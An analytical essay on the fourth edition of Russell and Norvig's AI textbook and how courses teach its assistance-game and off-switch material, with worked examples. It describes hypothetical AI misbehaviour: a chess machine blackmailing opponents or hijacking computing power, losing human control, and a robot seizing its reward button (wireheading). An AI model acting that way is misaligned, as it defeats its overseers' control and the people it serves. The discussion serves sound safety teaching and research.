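Pearson published the fourth edition of the textbook on 28 April 2020, about six months after *Human Compatible* came out. Russell and Norvig make the case against fixed objectives in the opening chapter and spread the mathematics over the later chapters it builds on. They refer readers in section 1.5 to chapter 16 for the machine that lets people switch it off, chapter 18 for assistance games, chapter 22 for inverse reinforcement learning and chapter 27 for the difficulties with human preferences.

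Those numbers apply to the US edition. Pearson also sells a Global Edition, which orders the chapters differently. Probabilistic programming moves from chapter 15 to chapter 18, so the chapters on decisions come one place earlier. An extra chapter on knowledge in learning moves the chapters after it one place later.

| Subject | US edition | Global Edition | Pages in the Global Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
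| Why machines need a new model | 1.1.5 | 1.1 | within 19–23 |
| Risks and benefits of AI | 1.5 | 1.5 | 49–52 |
| Letting people switch the machine off | chapter 16 | 15.7, "Unknown Preferences" | 543–547 |
| Assistance games | chapter 18 | chapter 17 | within 589–635 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | chapter 22 | 23.6 | 863–866 |
| Difficulties with human preferences | chapter 27 | chapter 28 | within 1032–1056 |

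If a syllabus gives the US chapter numbers, a student with the Global Edition who looks for the off switch in chapter 16 will find Markov decision processes. In that edition, chapter 18 covers probabilistic programming, chapter 22 deep learning and chapter 27 computer vision.

The fourth edition covers assistance games in its chapter on multiagent decision making, which Russell and Norvig wrote with Michael Wooldridge. The table of contents does not list them separately. Anca Dragan, one of the four researchers who defined assistance games in 2016, is among the book's nine contributing writers.

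### The safety argument moves to chapter 1

Russell and Norvig begin section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines", by granting that the standard model has been a useful guide. It still suits chess or finding the shortest route, because those tasks come with an objective built in. Their example of a harder task is designing a self-driving car. If the designer asks only for safety, the safest car is one that stays in the garage, because every trip carries some risk from other drivers or failing equipment.

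The designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give risk. Suppose that arriving is worth 1 point and that a trip has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody. The car should set off only if the penalty for an injury is less than a million points. The designer has to choose that penalty, along with others for annoying other drivers and for braking hard enough to shake up the passenger.

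In a laboratory, a designer who gets the objective wrong can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Russell and Norvig point out that most AI research has taken place under these conditions, and that this fix no longer works once a system acts in the real world. They add that the same mistake will do more damage in a more intelligent system.

Russell and Norvig return to chess and imagine a machine that can reason and act beyond the board. It might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking, or hijack extra computing power. They argue that this would be neither stupid nor insane, since winning is the machine's only objective. The danger comes from combining a crude objective with a wide choice of actions. In an ordinary chess program, a crude objective does no harm because the program chooses only among legal moves.

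Russell and Norvig name two problems in section 1.5. The "gorilla problem" is losing control to something more intelligent. About seven million years ago, one primate's descendants split into the lines that led to gorillas and to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no control over their future. The "King Midas problem" is named after the king on Russell's 2016 slides. They also repeat the Wiener remark from those slides and add that Wiener began to think about the long-term future of AI after Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat Samuel.

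Much of this is familiar from the 2009 edition, but the survey of other people's opinions is nearly gone. Yudkowsky and Omohundro are now cited together in a single parenthesis. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears in a sentence on how the concern spread, along with Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Martin Rees and Elon Musk. Russell and Norvig make the argument themselves, as "we", in the chapter that every course starts with. The argument now begins with the mistaken objective, which was one of three hazards in 2009.

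Russell and Norvig ask whether the gorilla problem is a reason to stop work on AI and give up its benefits. They answer that people would be right to be cautious about a superhuman AI that arrived from outer space as a black box, but that people design AI systems themselves, so a machine that took control would be the result of a design failure. This argument has aged badly because, as Russell himself later complained, language models are opaque. People still make these models, but they are closer to the black box than the passage implies. The argument works better as a recommendation about how to build AI than as a description of how companies now build it.

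At the end of section 1.1.5, Russell and Norvig write that a machine that knows it doesn't know the complete objective has an incentive to act cautiously, ask permission, learn by observation and defer to human control. They give no conditions there, although the off-switch theorem holds only under several. A student who reads only chapter 1 will therefore learn a stronger claim than anyone has proved.

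### A more general definition

In its list of the fourth edition's new features, Pearson describes the definition of AI systems as "generalized". The agent may now be uncertain about the true objectives of the people it works for. Russell (2019) had put the same change on a slide in *Provably Beneficial AI* more than a year before publication. In the first three editions the objective is "given to machine", and in the fourth it is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that the machine has to infer from its effects, in this case what people do.

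In the notation of the older editions, the machine now has to average over possible preferences θ as well as over possible outcomes *s*:

EU(*a*) = Σ over θ of P(θ | *e*) · Σ over *s* of P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*; θ)

Here *e* is the evidence from human behaviour. If the machine assigns probability 1 to one value of θ, the outer sum disappears, leaving the old formula. In *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a 2021 Berkeley course taught from the fourth edition, Russell and Song accordingly call the standard model a special case, in which a person can program the objective exactly and correctly.

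This relationship is convenient for a textbook, because every old algorithm remains correct for its special case and can stay in the book. Chapter 2, which defines rational agents, keeps its four section titles from the third edition. The new definition also changes less than it may seem to, since uncertainty about θ makes no difference to a machine that can't learn anything from people before it acts. The machine in the textbook's worked example can learn from people first.

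### Harriet, Robbie and the paperclips

The example is a small game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues invented for their proof that an expert's demonstration can be a poor lesson. In the textbook, the human is Harriet and the robot is Robbie. They make office supplies. Harriet values a paperclip at θ dollars and a staple at 1 − θ, so *p* paperclips and *s* staples are worth

θ*p* + (1 − θ)*s*

Robbie knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Harriet goes first and makes 2 paperclips, 2 staples, or 1 of each. Robbie sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The game then ends, and both receive a score equal to the value to Harriet of everything they made.

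Robbie will learn nothing more, so he should act as if θ were equal to *m*, its average under his beliefs. Paperclips are then worth 90*m*, staples 90(1 − *m*) and the mixture 50, whatever *m* is. The mixture is best when neither 90*m* nor 90(1 − *m*) exceeds 50, that is, when *m* is between 4/9 and 5/9 (about 0.444 and 0.556).

Suppose first that Harriet ignores Robbie and makes whatever she likes best. Two paperclips are worth 2θ to her, two staples 2(1 − θ) and one of each 1, so she makes two paperclips if θ is above one half, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly one half. If Robbie sees two paperclips, he concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, so he makes 90 paperclips, worth 67.5 on average. If he sees two staples, he makes 90 staples. If he sees one of each, he concludes that θ is one half and makes 50 of each.

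But Harriet can work all this out in advance. Her choice also settles what Robbie makes, and Robbie makes far more than she does. Here are her options if θ is 0.49, the value Russell uses on his slides:

| Harriet makes | Worth to her at once | Robbie then makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $45.08 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $51.00 |
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $46.92 |

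Harriet slightly prefers staples, so if she were alone she would make two of them. But if she does that here, Robbie will conclude that she cares much more about staples than she does. By making one of each, she gives up 2 cents and ends up $4.08 better off overall.

The same reasoning gives her rule for every θ. Two paperclips lead to a total of 92θ, two staples to 92(1 − θ) and one of each to 51. She should make one of each when it beats both alternatives:

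92θ ≤ 51 and 92(1 − θ) ≤ 51

The solution is 41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92, or from about 0.446 to 0.554. Above that range she makes paperclips, and below it staples.

Harriet's new policy slightly changes what Robbie can infer from her actions, so he has to reconsider his replies. If she makes two paperclips, θ is between 51/92 and 1, with an average of about 0.777, so 90 paperclips are worth about 69.9 to her, against 50 for the mixture. The case of two staples is symmetric. If she makes one of each, θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, with an average of one half, so the mixture is worth 50 and either of the other choices 45. His replies are therefore the same as before, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes this an equilibrium.

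Teaching Robbie costs Harriet at most about 11 cents, at the edges of the range. Her thresholds are close to Robbie's own switching points of 0.444 and 0.556 because her choice matters mainly for its effect on his, which has 90 items at stake.

The gain is also small on average. If Harriet ignored Robbie, they would earn $69.00 averaged over all values of θ. Teaching him raises the average to about $69.27. Her tastes are balanced enough for her to make one of each for only 11% of the values of θ, and the gain in those cases averages $2.50. Even if Robbie could read her mind, the overall average would be less than a cent higher, because he has only three options and her three possible signals give him almost all the information he can use.

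The effect also depends on the numbers in the example. If Robbie could make fewer than 45 of each instead of 50, the mixture would never be worth asking for, and Harriet would do best to act as if she were alone.

The game also has a perverse second equilibrium, in which Harriet uses staples to mean "I like paperclips" and paperclips to mean "I like staples". If Robbie knew the code, he would reply correctly, and neither would gain by abandoning it alone. They would earn about a dollar less on average, since Harriet's own two items would usually be the wrong ones. The code illustrates, in a simple case, the coordination problem left open in 2016, because Robbie can't interpret what Harriet does without knowing her policy.

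Robbie also has to rely on a single action by Harriet. If she values paperclips at 95 cents and makes two staples by accident, he will make 90 staples and the total will be $4.60 instead of $87.40. He can't ask whether she meant it, and she can't stop him. He has no option to do nothing, which would matter if Harriet wanted no more office supplies, but the prior rules that out. The example introduces teaching and inference well, but it has no danger, off switch or deference, so a student can work through it without meeting the safety argument.

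### The difficulties in chapter 27

Russell and Norvig name two main difficulties for the new approach. First, people's choices depend on their preferences through a very complex cognitive architecture, and a machine has to work backwards through it to recover the preferences. Second, people may not have consistent preferences, either individually or as a group.

In his lectures Russell gives longer lists of complications. His 2019 slides describe people as computationally limited and emotional, with behaviour organised in a hierarchy. In *The Future of AI*, the closing lecture of the 2021 Berkeley course, they may also be unsure of their own preferences. Hierarchy matters because people mostly choose plans, not individual movements. If someone walks past a cheaper café on the way to meet a friend, a robot that scored each step separately might wrongly conclude that she likes expensive coffee.

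Another entry on the 2019 slides is "Nasty", where Russell proposes to give zero weight to any preference for other people's suffering, along with pride and envy. Most people would agree about sadism, but the proposal is hard to reconcile with his first principle, under which the machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences. The rule comes from the designer, and the machine could not learn it by watching a sadist. Designers therefore still fix part of the objective in advance and have to get that part right.

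A further problem arises when members of a group disagree about facts as well as values. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if everybody has the same beliefs about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without hurting another maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Critch, Russell and Desai found in 2018 that when beliefs differ, the weights have to change over time in favour of whoever predicts better. Suppose two people start with equal weight, and one thinks there is a 90% chance of a drought while the other thinks there is a 10% chance. If the drought comes, the weights become 90% and 10%. Both would agree to this beforehand because each expects to be right, but whoever turns out to be wrong ends up with a machine that mostly serves the other person.

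### How much of the book still assumes a fixed objective

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig say that machines need a new model. They then acknowledge that nearly all AI research has taken place within the standard model, so "almost all of the technical material in this edition reflects that intellectual framework." They call this "perhaps unfortunate" and describe the exceptions as early results.

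The contents of the Global Edition allow a rough estimate of the size of the exceptions. "Unknown Preferences" takes up 4 pages and inverse reinforcement learning 3. If assistance games take another 3, the technical material comes to about 10 of 1,136 pages, or less than 1%. The prose arguments in chapter 1 add about 4 pages and the discussion of difficulties near the end perhaps 5, which brings the total to 19 pages, or 1.7%. A generous count comes to about 40 pages, or 3.5%. It includes the whole 19-page section on ethics, most of which covers other subjects such as privacy, fairness and the future of work, and the 7 pages on humans and robots in the robotics chapter.

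These percentages make the book look more one-sided than it is, because much of the rest takes no position on objectives. A chapter on logic or Bayesian networks is about working out what is true, which a machine has to do whatever its goal is and however sure it is of that goal. A fairer comparison is with the chapters that need somebody to supply an objective. In his 2021 lecture, under the heading "Rebuild AI on a New Foundation", Russell listed the fields that would have to drop this assumption:

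- In search and planning, the designer supplies a goal and the cost of each action.
- Constraint satisfaction needs a list of hard and soft constraints.
- Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning need a reward function.
- Supervised learning needs a loss function, which gives the cost of each kind of mistake.
- Robotics needs all of these.

In the Global Edition, the chapters on these subjects take up about 390 pages, or a third of the book, compared with roughly 10 pages of technical material on unknown objectives.

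Russell's 2019 slides give two examples of what the rebuilding might involve, one of which is an image classifier. The usual method treats every mistake as equally bad, but Russell mentions a classifier that labelled a person as a gorilla, after which the company spent millions repairing its public relations. He proposes that the classifier should be uncertain about how bad each mistake is. Suppose it thinks one label is 60% likely to be right and another 40%. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and saying "don't know" has a loss of 0.5, the classifier should use the likelier label, which has an expected loss of 0.4. But if there is a 10% chance that wrongly using that label has a loss of 100, its expected loss rises to 0.4 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 4.36. The other label has an expected loss of 0.6, so "don't know" is now the best answer, and the classifier can ask people for guidance.

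The other example concerns planning. A traditional planner given the goal "fetch some coffee" considers only coffee. Under the new model, the request is evidence that coffee is worth more to the person than the robot had assumed. The robot is still uncertain about everything else in the house, but this doesn't matter as long as it leaves everything else alone. Russell argues that leaving things alone is usually good, because people have already arranged the world roughly to suit their preferences. If there is a vase on the table, somebody probably wants it there. The argument is weaker where people have had no power to change things. People did not choose to have malaria, for example, and a robot that inferred their preferences from the current state of the world would be too slow to act against it.

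Both examples are sketches on slides, and neither gives an algorithm that could replace a chapter. Russell and Norvig could hardly have rewritten 390 pages around methods that did not yet exist. Still, they call the standard model inadequate in the first chapter, and students then spend most of a course on it.

### The exercises and the code

The printed fourth edition has no end-of-chapter exercises. Pearson says all the exercises are on a new website, so the public exercise bank is a reasonable place to look for practice problems on the new material.

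The off switch appears in chapter 16 of the book, but none of the problems on that chapter's page of AIMA Exercises, *Making Simple Decisions*, mentions a machine that is unsure what somebody wants, or one that people might shut down. (AIMA is the usual abbreviation of the textbook's title.) The problems are about lotteries, used cars, boxes of sweets, airport sites and whether a student should buy a textbook.

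Some of the mathematics appears under other names. In the last exercise, students prove that information never has negative value, which is the idea behind the off-switch theorem. They then explain why some people would still prefer not to know something, such as the sex of their baby.

Another exercise is close to Neth's objection. A buyer can get a car for $1,500. The car is worth $2,000 in good condition and otherwise needs $700 of repairs, so buying it earns $500 or loses $200. The buyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the car is good, which makes buying it worth 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 200 = $290. A mechanic will test the car for $50. Good cars pass 80% of the time and bad ones 35%. If the car fails, the chance that it is good drops to 0.14 / 0.335, or about 42%, and buying it is still worth about $93. The buyer would buy the car whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. Neth's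 robot Rob is in the same position when he would book the hotel even after Alice said no. A teacher could turn this exercise into a problem about deference by replacing the mechanic with a person who has a veto.

The fourth edition gives game theory its own chapter, but the exercise bank still includes it in *Making Complex Decisions*, as in the third edition. The 25 problems there include the prisoner's dilemma, two kinds of auction and the overtime rules of the National Hockey League. None has two players who share a payoff that only one of them knows. Students do practise the parts of an assistance game, such as updating a belief about a hidden state. They also compute a robot's best policy for different values of one reward, from −100 to +3, and explain why the policy changes, which shows how much it depends on the reward the designer chooses.

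The textbook's website also has code in Python, Java and JavaScript. These two pages refer to the code repository for Bayesian networks and for simulating a grid world, both tools of the standard model. A teacher who wanted to set a problem on assistance games would have to write it, though the paperclip game takes only a few lines of code and is easy to vary.

### Is there a fifth edition?

Pearson, Russell and Norvig do not appear to have announced a fifth edition of the textbook, though several websites advertise one. One site promised it for the second quarter of 2023, with new chapters on explainable AI and AI safety, and attributed the plan to Russell and Norvig without saying where they had announced it. Pearson went on selling the fourth edition after that date. Its US listing, dated December 2021, and its Australian listing for the Global Edition, dated 29 July 2024, are both for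 the fourth edition.

The textbook's 2020 account of assistance games predates the house-building experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues and the learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. A teacher who wants to show students that the idea can work on problems larger than the paperclip example has to use research papers.

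## Introductory AI courses after the fourth edition

A teacher can adopt the fourth edition without teaching anything about assistance games, because the book is far too long for one term and the pages on the new model are few and scattered. Well over a thousand universities use some edition of the book, but the slides and schedules that teachers have put online suggest that few introductory courses do more than mention the idea.

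### How widely universities use the book

In 2013 MIRI called the book by far the dominant textbook in the field and said 1,200 universities used it. CERN's biography *Russell, Stuart* gives a figure of over 1,400 universities in 128 countries. By March 2022 Wikipedia's *Stuart J. Russell* gave more than 1,500 in 135 countries.

These totals are poor evidence about the fourth edition. If no university stopped using the book, four fifths of the 1,500 had adopted it seven years before that edition came out. Each university also counts once, however many teachers and students it has. The University of Illinois teaches its AI course to about 350 students a term, with one teacher in the autumn and another in the spring. If one of them dropped the book, the university would still be counted.

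The book was the 22nd most cited publication in computer science in 2013, according to MIRI, and ten years later it had over 59,000 citations on Google Scholar. These counts measure its use in research rather than teaching, and the citations may refer to any edition and any part of the book, including the definition of a rational agent that Russell now wants to change. The CERN biography also mentions translations into 14 languages, so many students can read some edition in their own language, though not necessarily the fourth.

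The most direct evidence about teaching comes from Open Syllabus, a project that collects course syllabuses and counts the titles on them. Each title counts once per syllabus, even if it is only further reading, so a course that assigns twenty sections of the textbook adds no more to the count than one that merely recommends it. The collection also has a strong geographical bias. According to *Open Syllabus Explorer* (2019), the collection's six million syllabuses were all in English, and more than half came from the United States.

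The textbook is not in the project's overall top twenty, which Study International's *most popular university books* reprints. James Stewart's *Calculus* is first, with 18,299 appearances, and the twentieth book has 9,336, so the AI textbook must have fewer. One computer science book, *Introduction to Algorithms*, is 17th. This is compatible with the AI textbook's dominance in its own field, since far more students have to take calculus or algorithms than AI. The list gives titles without editions, so even an exact rank for the textbook would not show how many courses had moved to the fourth edition.

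### Adopting, assigning, lecturing and examining

A course can adopt the fourth edition, assign the pages on the new model, lecture on them, or examine students on them. The adoption figures cover only the first. Assigned pages show that the teacher wanted students to read the material, and a lecture shows that the teacher gave it some of the limited class time. An exam question is the strongest evidence that a course teaches the model, because students have to understand the material well enough to use it.

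A course can do any of these without the others. A teacher can lecture on the off switch from Russell's slides without assigning the book's material on it. Another can assign all of chapter 1, including the argument against fixed objectives, and then set quizzes that don't cover it. Teachers have done both. Students in the first course see the mathematics but may never read the full argument, while those in the second read the argument but never have to use it.

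### CS 188 in spring 2021

Berkeley's introductory AI course, CS 188, is the best place to look for the new material, because three of the four researchers who defined the assistance game in 2016 taught it in 2021. Russell taught it with Dawn Song in the spring, and Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel taught it in the autumn.

Russell and Song used the fourth edition as their textbook. Their opening slides define a rational agent in the old way, as one that maximises its expected utility, and end with the three principles under the heading "A new model for AI". A student's lecture notes, *CS 188*, place this material in the second lecture, on 20 January, just before the example of a vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to clean it up again.

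The new model also affected how the lecturers classified problems. On 25 January they went through the usual questions about an agent's environment, such as whether the agent can see all of it and whether other agents are present. The student's list ends with "Known physics?" and "Known perf measure". The last item is a small change, but it makes an unknown objective one of the ordinary features students learn to use when describing problems in the course.

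#### The off switch as a forecast

The off switch came up in March, in the lectures on decisions. Russell and Song, in *Decision Networks and VPI*, introduce the value of information with a person who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The chance of sun is 70%. The outcomes have these utilities:

| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 100 | 0 |
| Take the umbrella | 20 | 70 |

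Without a forecast, leaving it is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 and taking it is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 35, so the person leaves it. A forecast of bad weather comes up on 17% of sunny days and 77% of rainy ones, or 35% of days in all. After a bad forecast, the chance of sun falls to 34% and taking the umbrella is the better choice, worth 53. After a good forecast, leaving it is worth 89. Someone who looks at the forecast first can therefore expect

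0.65 × 89 + 0.35 × 53 = 76.4

and the forecast is worth 76.4 − 70 = 6.4. In general, the value of a piece of evidence *E* is

VPI(*E*) = Σ over *e* of P(*e*) · max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*) − max over *a* of EU(*a*)

VPI stands for the value of perfect information. Russell and Song then apply the same reasoning to a robot that is unsure what a person wants, with the person's answer replacing the weather forecast. Their example has the same numbers as the hotel booking in *Human Compatible*, 10 for acting at once and 18 for waiting.

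This is an efficient way to teach the result, because students have just learned that information never has negative value and can treat the off switch as one more example. But the analogy hides the most important condition, which is that the person is free to ignore the information. The umbrella forecast is often wrong, but it can't do harm because the person can ignore it. A robot that waits has given up that freedom. If the forecast were a coin toss, a person who could ignore it would still get 70 by leaving the umbrella at home. A person who had to obey it would get 70 half the time and 35 the other half, an average of 52.5. Neth makes this distinction between hearing a person's answer and having to obey it.

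Russell and Song's slide does not make this distinction. They write that a machine that is explicitly uncertain about a person's preferences "will defer to the human". The off-switch material takes up the last six of the deck's 22 slides. In the student's notes it continues into the next lecture, on 17 March, and consists of two short points: a machine that optimises the wrong preferences causes problems, and a person will let the robot act only if the utility is above zero. The notes do not show how the robot compares 10 with 18.

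Later in the same lecture, the class moved on to Markov decision processes, whose definition includes the reward function. The course then went back to the standard model for most of the next month.

A student might have found this confusing by the time the class reached reinforcement learning in April. The notes describe its "new twist" as not knowing the transition probabilities or the reward function, which sounds like the uncertainty in an assistance game. But a reinforcement learner receives its reward after every step, while the robot in an assistance game has no such signal. Although the learner may not know in advance which squares are good, the rewards define what "good" means.

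#### The last lecture

Russell gave the last of the 37 numbered lectures, "The Future of AI", on 30 April. It covered the assistance game, the weaknesses of deep learning, and probabilistic programming, a way of writing models of uncertain events as computer programs. His main example of probabilistic programming was a system that uses signals from 150 seismic stations to detect nuclear tests.

The second half covered the standard model and its King Midas problem, then the three principles, the assistance game and the two off-switch theorems. Russell also gave the students several arguments against worrying about AI and left them to find the flaws. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another is that horses are stronger than people and nobody asks for a proof that horses are safe. A third is that machines have never killed millions of people,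 so they never will. But calculators do only one thing and have no plans, horses cannot outwit people, and the last argument would have applied equally well to any new weapon the day before its first use.

In one exchange on the slides, someone from "FB", presumably Facebook, objects that only an extremely stupid person would deploy a powerful system with the wrong objective. Russell offers clickthrough as an example. The person replies that the company stopped using clickthrough as its sole objective a couple of years earlier, because it was the wrong objective. So competent engineers do deploy bad objectives at enormous scale, but here they also noticed the mistake and changed the objective. Russell expects this way of correcting mistakes to fail with more capable machines. The example is better evidence for his claim that wrong objectives are common than for his claim that they will be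 impossible to fix.

On his summary slide, Russell wrote, "It isn't “AI safety” or “AI Ethics,” it's AI". He meant that designing machines around people's real objectives is part of the definition of the field, just as civil engineers do not treat building bridges that stay up as a separate specialism. In the next line, he acknowledged that the problems of misuse and overuse are completely unsolved.

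The new model appeared in three or four of the 37 lectures, which is a lot for an introductory course. These lectures covered the formulation, a worked calculation and the safety argument. The midterm and final exam together made up 55% of the grade, but the lecture materials don't show whether either had a question on the off switch.

### CS 188 in autumn 2021

Dragan and Abbeel had worked with Russell on the 2016 assistance game and the off-switch paper. If an instructor's belief in the idea were enough to get it into an introductory course, their version of CS 188 should have included it.

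In *Introduction*, their opening slides, Dragan and Abbeel (2021) promise to discuss what people should and should not worry about, and how to fix the things they should worry about. Many of the slides are pictures, so Dragan may well have talked about misspecified objectives while showing them. The written definitions, however, are those of the standard model. The slides define "rational" as maximally achieving "pre-defined goals" and sum up the course as "Maximize Your Expected Utility". Dragan and Abbeel recommend Russell and Norvig's book for further reading, without naming an edition, and warn that it is "not a course textbook".

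Abbeel gave the last lecture from slides he had made with his colleague Dan Klein. *Conclusion* presents three research frontiers: learning from unlabelled data, AI for science, and AI and ethics. The ethics part covers disinformation, bias and fairness, privacy and surveillance, metrics, and what Klein and Abbeel call algorithmic colonialism, in which companies in one country extract data and profits from many others. They list four experts to learn from, and Russell is not among them. The slides do not mention assistance games, the off switch or superintelligence.

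The closest the slides come to Russell's argument is Goodhart's law, under "Metrics", the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt is an example. Goodhart's law describes the problem but not a solution, so students could reasonably conclude that designers should choose better measures or use several of them, which is how the textbook dealt with the problem before 2020. The slides also list "human-in-the-loop" reinforcement learning, in which people take part in the machine's training, among frontier topics, but give no details. The last slide has a farewell message with the advice to "always maximize your expected utilities".

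The two terms differ in more than the lecturer's opinions, but comparing them is useful because the university, course and year are the same, and the autumn teachers knew the material as well as anyone. In autumn 2021, CS 294, a more specialised Berkeley course, spent its 12 October class on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The readings included the 2016 paper, the off-switch paper and the faster algorithm of Malik and colleagues. Most likely, any Berkeley student who looked for the material could find it, but Russell was the only one of its inventors who treated it as part of the foundations.

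### Reading lists that stop short

A reading list is often the clearest record of what a teacher took from the fourth edition. An intensive summer course in 2021 assigned sections of the book for nearly every class. The required reading for the first day included section 1.1, which ends with "Beneficial machines", the subsection that presents the argument about the self-driving car and the chess program that blackmails its opponent.

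After that, the list repeatedly stops short of the relevant sections. It includes sections 16.1 to 16.3 on simple decisions, but not 16.7, which covers a machine that lets people switch it off. It includes sections 22.1 to 22.5 on reinforcement learning, but not 22.6 on inverse reinforcement learning. It includes the first two sections of chapter 27, on the limits of AI and whether machines can think, but not the next section, on ethics. It omits all of chapter 18, which contains the paperclip game. A session on AI ethics took place two days before the final exam, after the last homework was due.

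The new sections are at the ends of their chapters, and a teacher with six weeks to cover the field naturally starts at the beginning of each one. Nothing suggests that this teacher was avoiding the subject. A student on this course would know that fixed objectives are supposed to be dangerous but not how the alternative works.

The schedule of another course, ECS 170, shows the same pattern four years later. The *Tentative Course Schedule* (2025) assigns all of chapter 1, including "Beneficial machines" and the section on risks and benefits, for two classes at the start of the autumn. Later readings include parts of the chapters on search, games, logic, learning and Markov decision processes, but nothing from chapters 16, 18 or 27.

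This schedule is also unusual in listing what the quizzes cover. Of the six, one is on search, one on adversarial search, three on supervised learning, and one on reinforcement learning. None covers chapter 1. But students handed in reading reflections almost every week, the first two days after the second class on that chapter, so some may have written about the argument. The two December classes on "selected topics" could also have included it.

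The chapter numbers on the schedule match the fourth edition, but they seem to mix its US and Global versions. The reading on perceptrons is listed as chapter 21, which is the US numbering, and the reading on convolutional networks as section 22.3, which is the Global numbering. In the US version, section 22.3 covers reinforcement learning.

### Teaching the idea without the textbook

Some courses introduce assistance games through Russell's other writing. At the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, an engineering college in Indiana, five students in the AI course CSSE 413, including Zhang and Lee, gave a presentation titled *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* on Russell's essay of the same name. It covers the three principles, the coffee example, inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game, which the students describe accurately.

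The students then say that the game "solves" both the value alignment problem and the off-switch problem. The theorems prove much less than this, though the students do add that the robot is provably beneficial only in "some cases". In their own, more cautious evaluation, they found the risks realistic and liked the idea of matching the robot's incentives to the human's, but expected differences between people's preferences to make training slow and expensive. They also worried that a machine serving society might give advice that hurts its own user, which is the problem of Harriet and Robbie in *Human Compatible*.

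Slides for a later Rose-Hulman course on the impact of AI cover the same essay. Rose-Hulman's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes a part of the argument that the CSSE 413 students left out, about a failure called wireheading. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine tries to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward comes from a person, the machine can collect a lot of it by changing the person or by taking control of whatever she uses to reward it.

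Suppose that a woman presses a button whenever a robot has tidied a room the way she likes, and that honest work earns 20 presses a day. A robot that counts presses would do better to seize the button and press it 1,000 times. In an assistance game, a press is evidence about her preferences and is not itself the reward. Once the robot controls the button, the probability of a press is 1 whatever she wants, so Bayes' rule gives

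*b′*(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) · 1

and the robot's belief stays where it was. It has gained nothing and has lost a source of information that it needed, so it is worse off. The argument depends on the robot's knowing that its own presses tell it nothing about her. If its designers had built in a model under which every press showed that she was happy, it would press the button and become more and more confident that it was doing a good job.

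The Rose-Hulman slides also show how Russell's ideas can change in teaching. One possible solution they give to the problem of people with evil preferences is a reward function that assigns negative value to other people's well-being. As worded, this describes sadism, whereas Russell proposes giving such preferences no weight. Another slide, from November 2024, contains the claim that AI has made no new advances and cannot make any, although ChatGPT had come out two years earlier.

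At Harvard, Ariel Procaccia taught CS 182 in autumn 2021 and covered the subject under ethics. The syllabus review in his slides, *Discussion* (Procaccia, 2021), lists 21 topics, including "value alignment" alongside fairness and a session by the university's programme for teaching ethics within computing courses. The slides also answer questions that came up in the course, including how far off human-level AI is and how to reduce the "existential threat to humanity". In reply, Procaccia quotes Russell and Norvig's remark that with superintelligence "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself".

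The question headed "Value alignment" is whether software that learns patterns from existing data should make value judgments at all, given that the patterns reflect the world as it is now. This is closer to the debate on fairness than to the off switch. The course used the term, but Russell's meaning was not the only one in use. The slides don't show whether Procaccia taught the assistance game itself.

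### A German course that treats it as mathematics

The fullest use of Russell's material outside Berkeley comes from a more advanced course, Automated Planning and Acting, at the University of Lübeck in summer 2021. Tanya Braun based part of it on a talk by Russell and recommended his popular book to students who were interested. Braun, in *Advanced Decision Making*, begins by listing what is wrong with the Markov decision processes the class had just studied:

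- the designer may formulate the wrong goal, because it is hard to write down a correct reward function;
- the agent may have only partial information about the state of the world;
- several agents may control the environment together.

Braun extends the model to address each problem, using "provably beneficial AI" for wrong goals, POMDPs for partial information and decentralised POMDPs for multiple agents. She presents a misspecified objective as a technical limitation comparable to a noisy sensor, which is very close to what Russell wants from the rest of the field. She also shows students Russell's comparison of the first three editions of the textbook with the fourth.

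The order of the topics suits the theory, since the 2016 game is a decentralised POMDP that the imaginary coordinator turns into an ordinary one. Braun's slides cover assistance games, POMDPs and decentralised POMDPs but do not connect them. The assistance game comes first, as a diagram and a list of what the players will do, before students have the tools to solve it. The POMDP section then works through a two-state example in detail, and the section on decentralised POMDPs describes agents moving on a grid and two people choosing a door with a tiger behind it. A short exercise could have shown students that the kitchen or the paperclip game is a case of the same model and much easier than the general one, which Braun describes as NEXP-complete, so any exact method must take exponential time in the worst case.

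Braun notes that a classifier's requests for guidance about which mistakes matter sometimes conflict with privacy, a point missing from Russell's slides. To serve people's preferences better, a machine has to find out more about them, and they may prefer it to know less. An assistance game could in principle include that preference in θ, but the robot would have to learn about it by watching them.

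Slides from the winter term show that the University of Lübeck taught the assistance game and the off switch again. The course did not rely on the textbook's pages on either topic, and Braun cites the book mainly for its section on POMDPs.

Assistance games fit naturally into reinforcement learning courses, which have to explain where rewards come from. Slides from a Stanford University course use the example of an agent that helps someone control their blood pressure. It gets +1 if the reading is in the healthy range and −0.05 if the person uses medication. With these rewards, the agent should recommend medication whenever it raises the chance of a healthy reading by more than five percentage points. If the side effects bothered the patient enough to make the penalty 0.3, the threshold would be thirty points. The slides include the question "What is the Reward?" and suggest learning it from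 people's decisions. Under "Value Alignment", they refer students to *Human Compatible* and to the work of Dragan, Milli and Hadfield-Menell.

### Eleven courses compared

The table lists these courses and one more introductory course, which Pooyan Jamshidi taught at the University of South Carolina in spring 2026. Seven are introductory and four are more advanced.

| Course | Level | Status of the book | Reading assigned from it | Where the new model appears |
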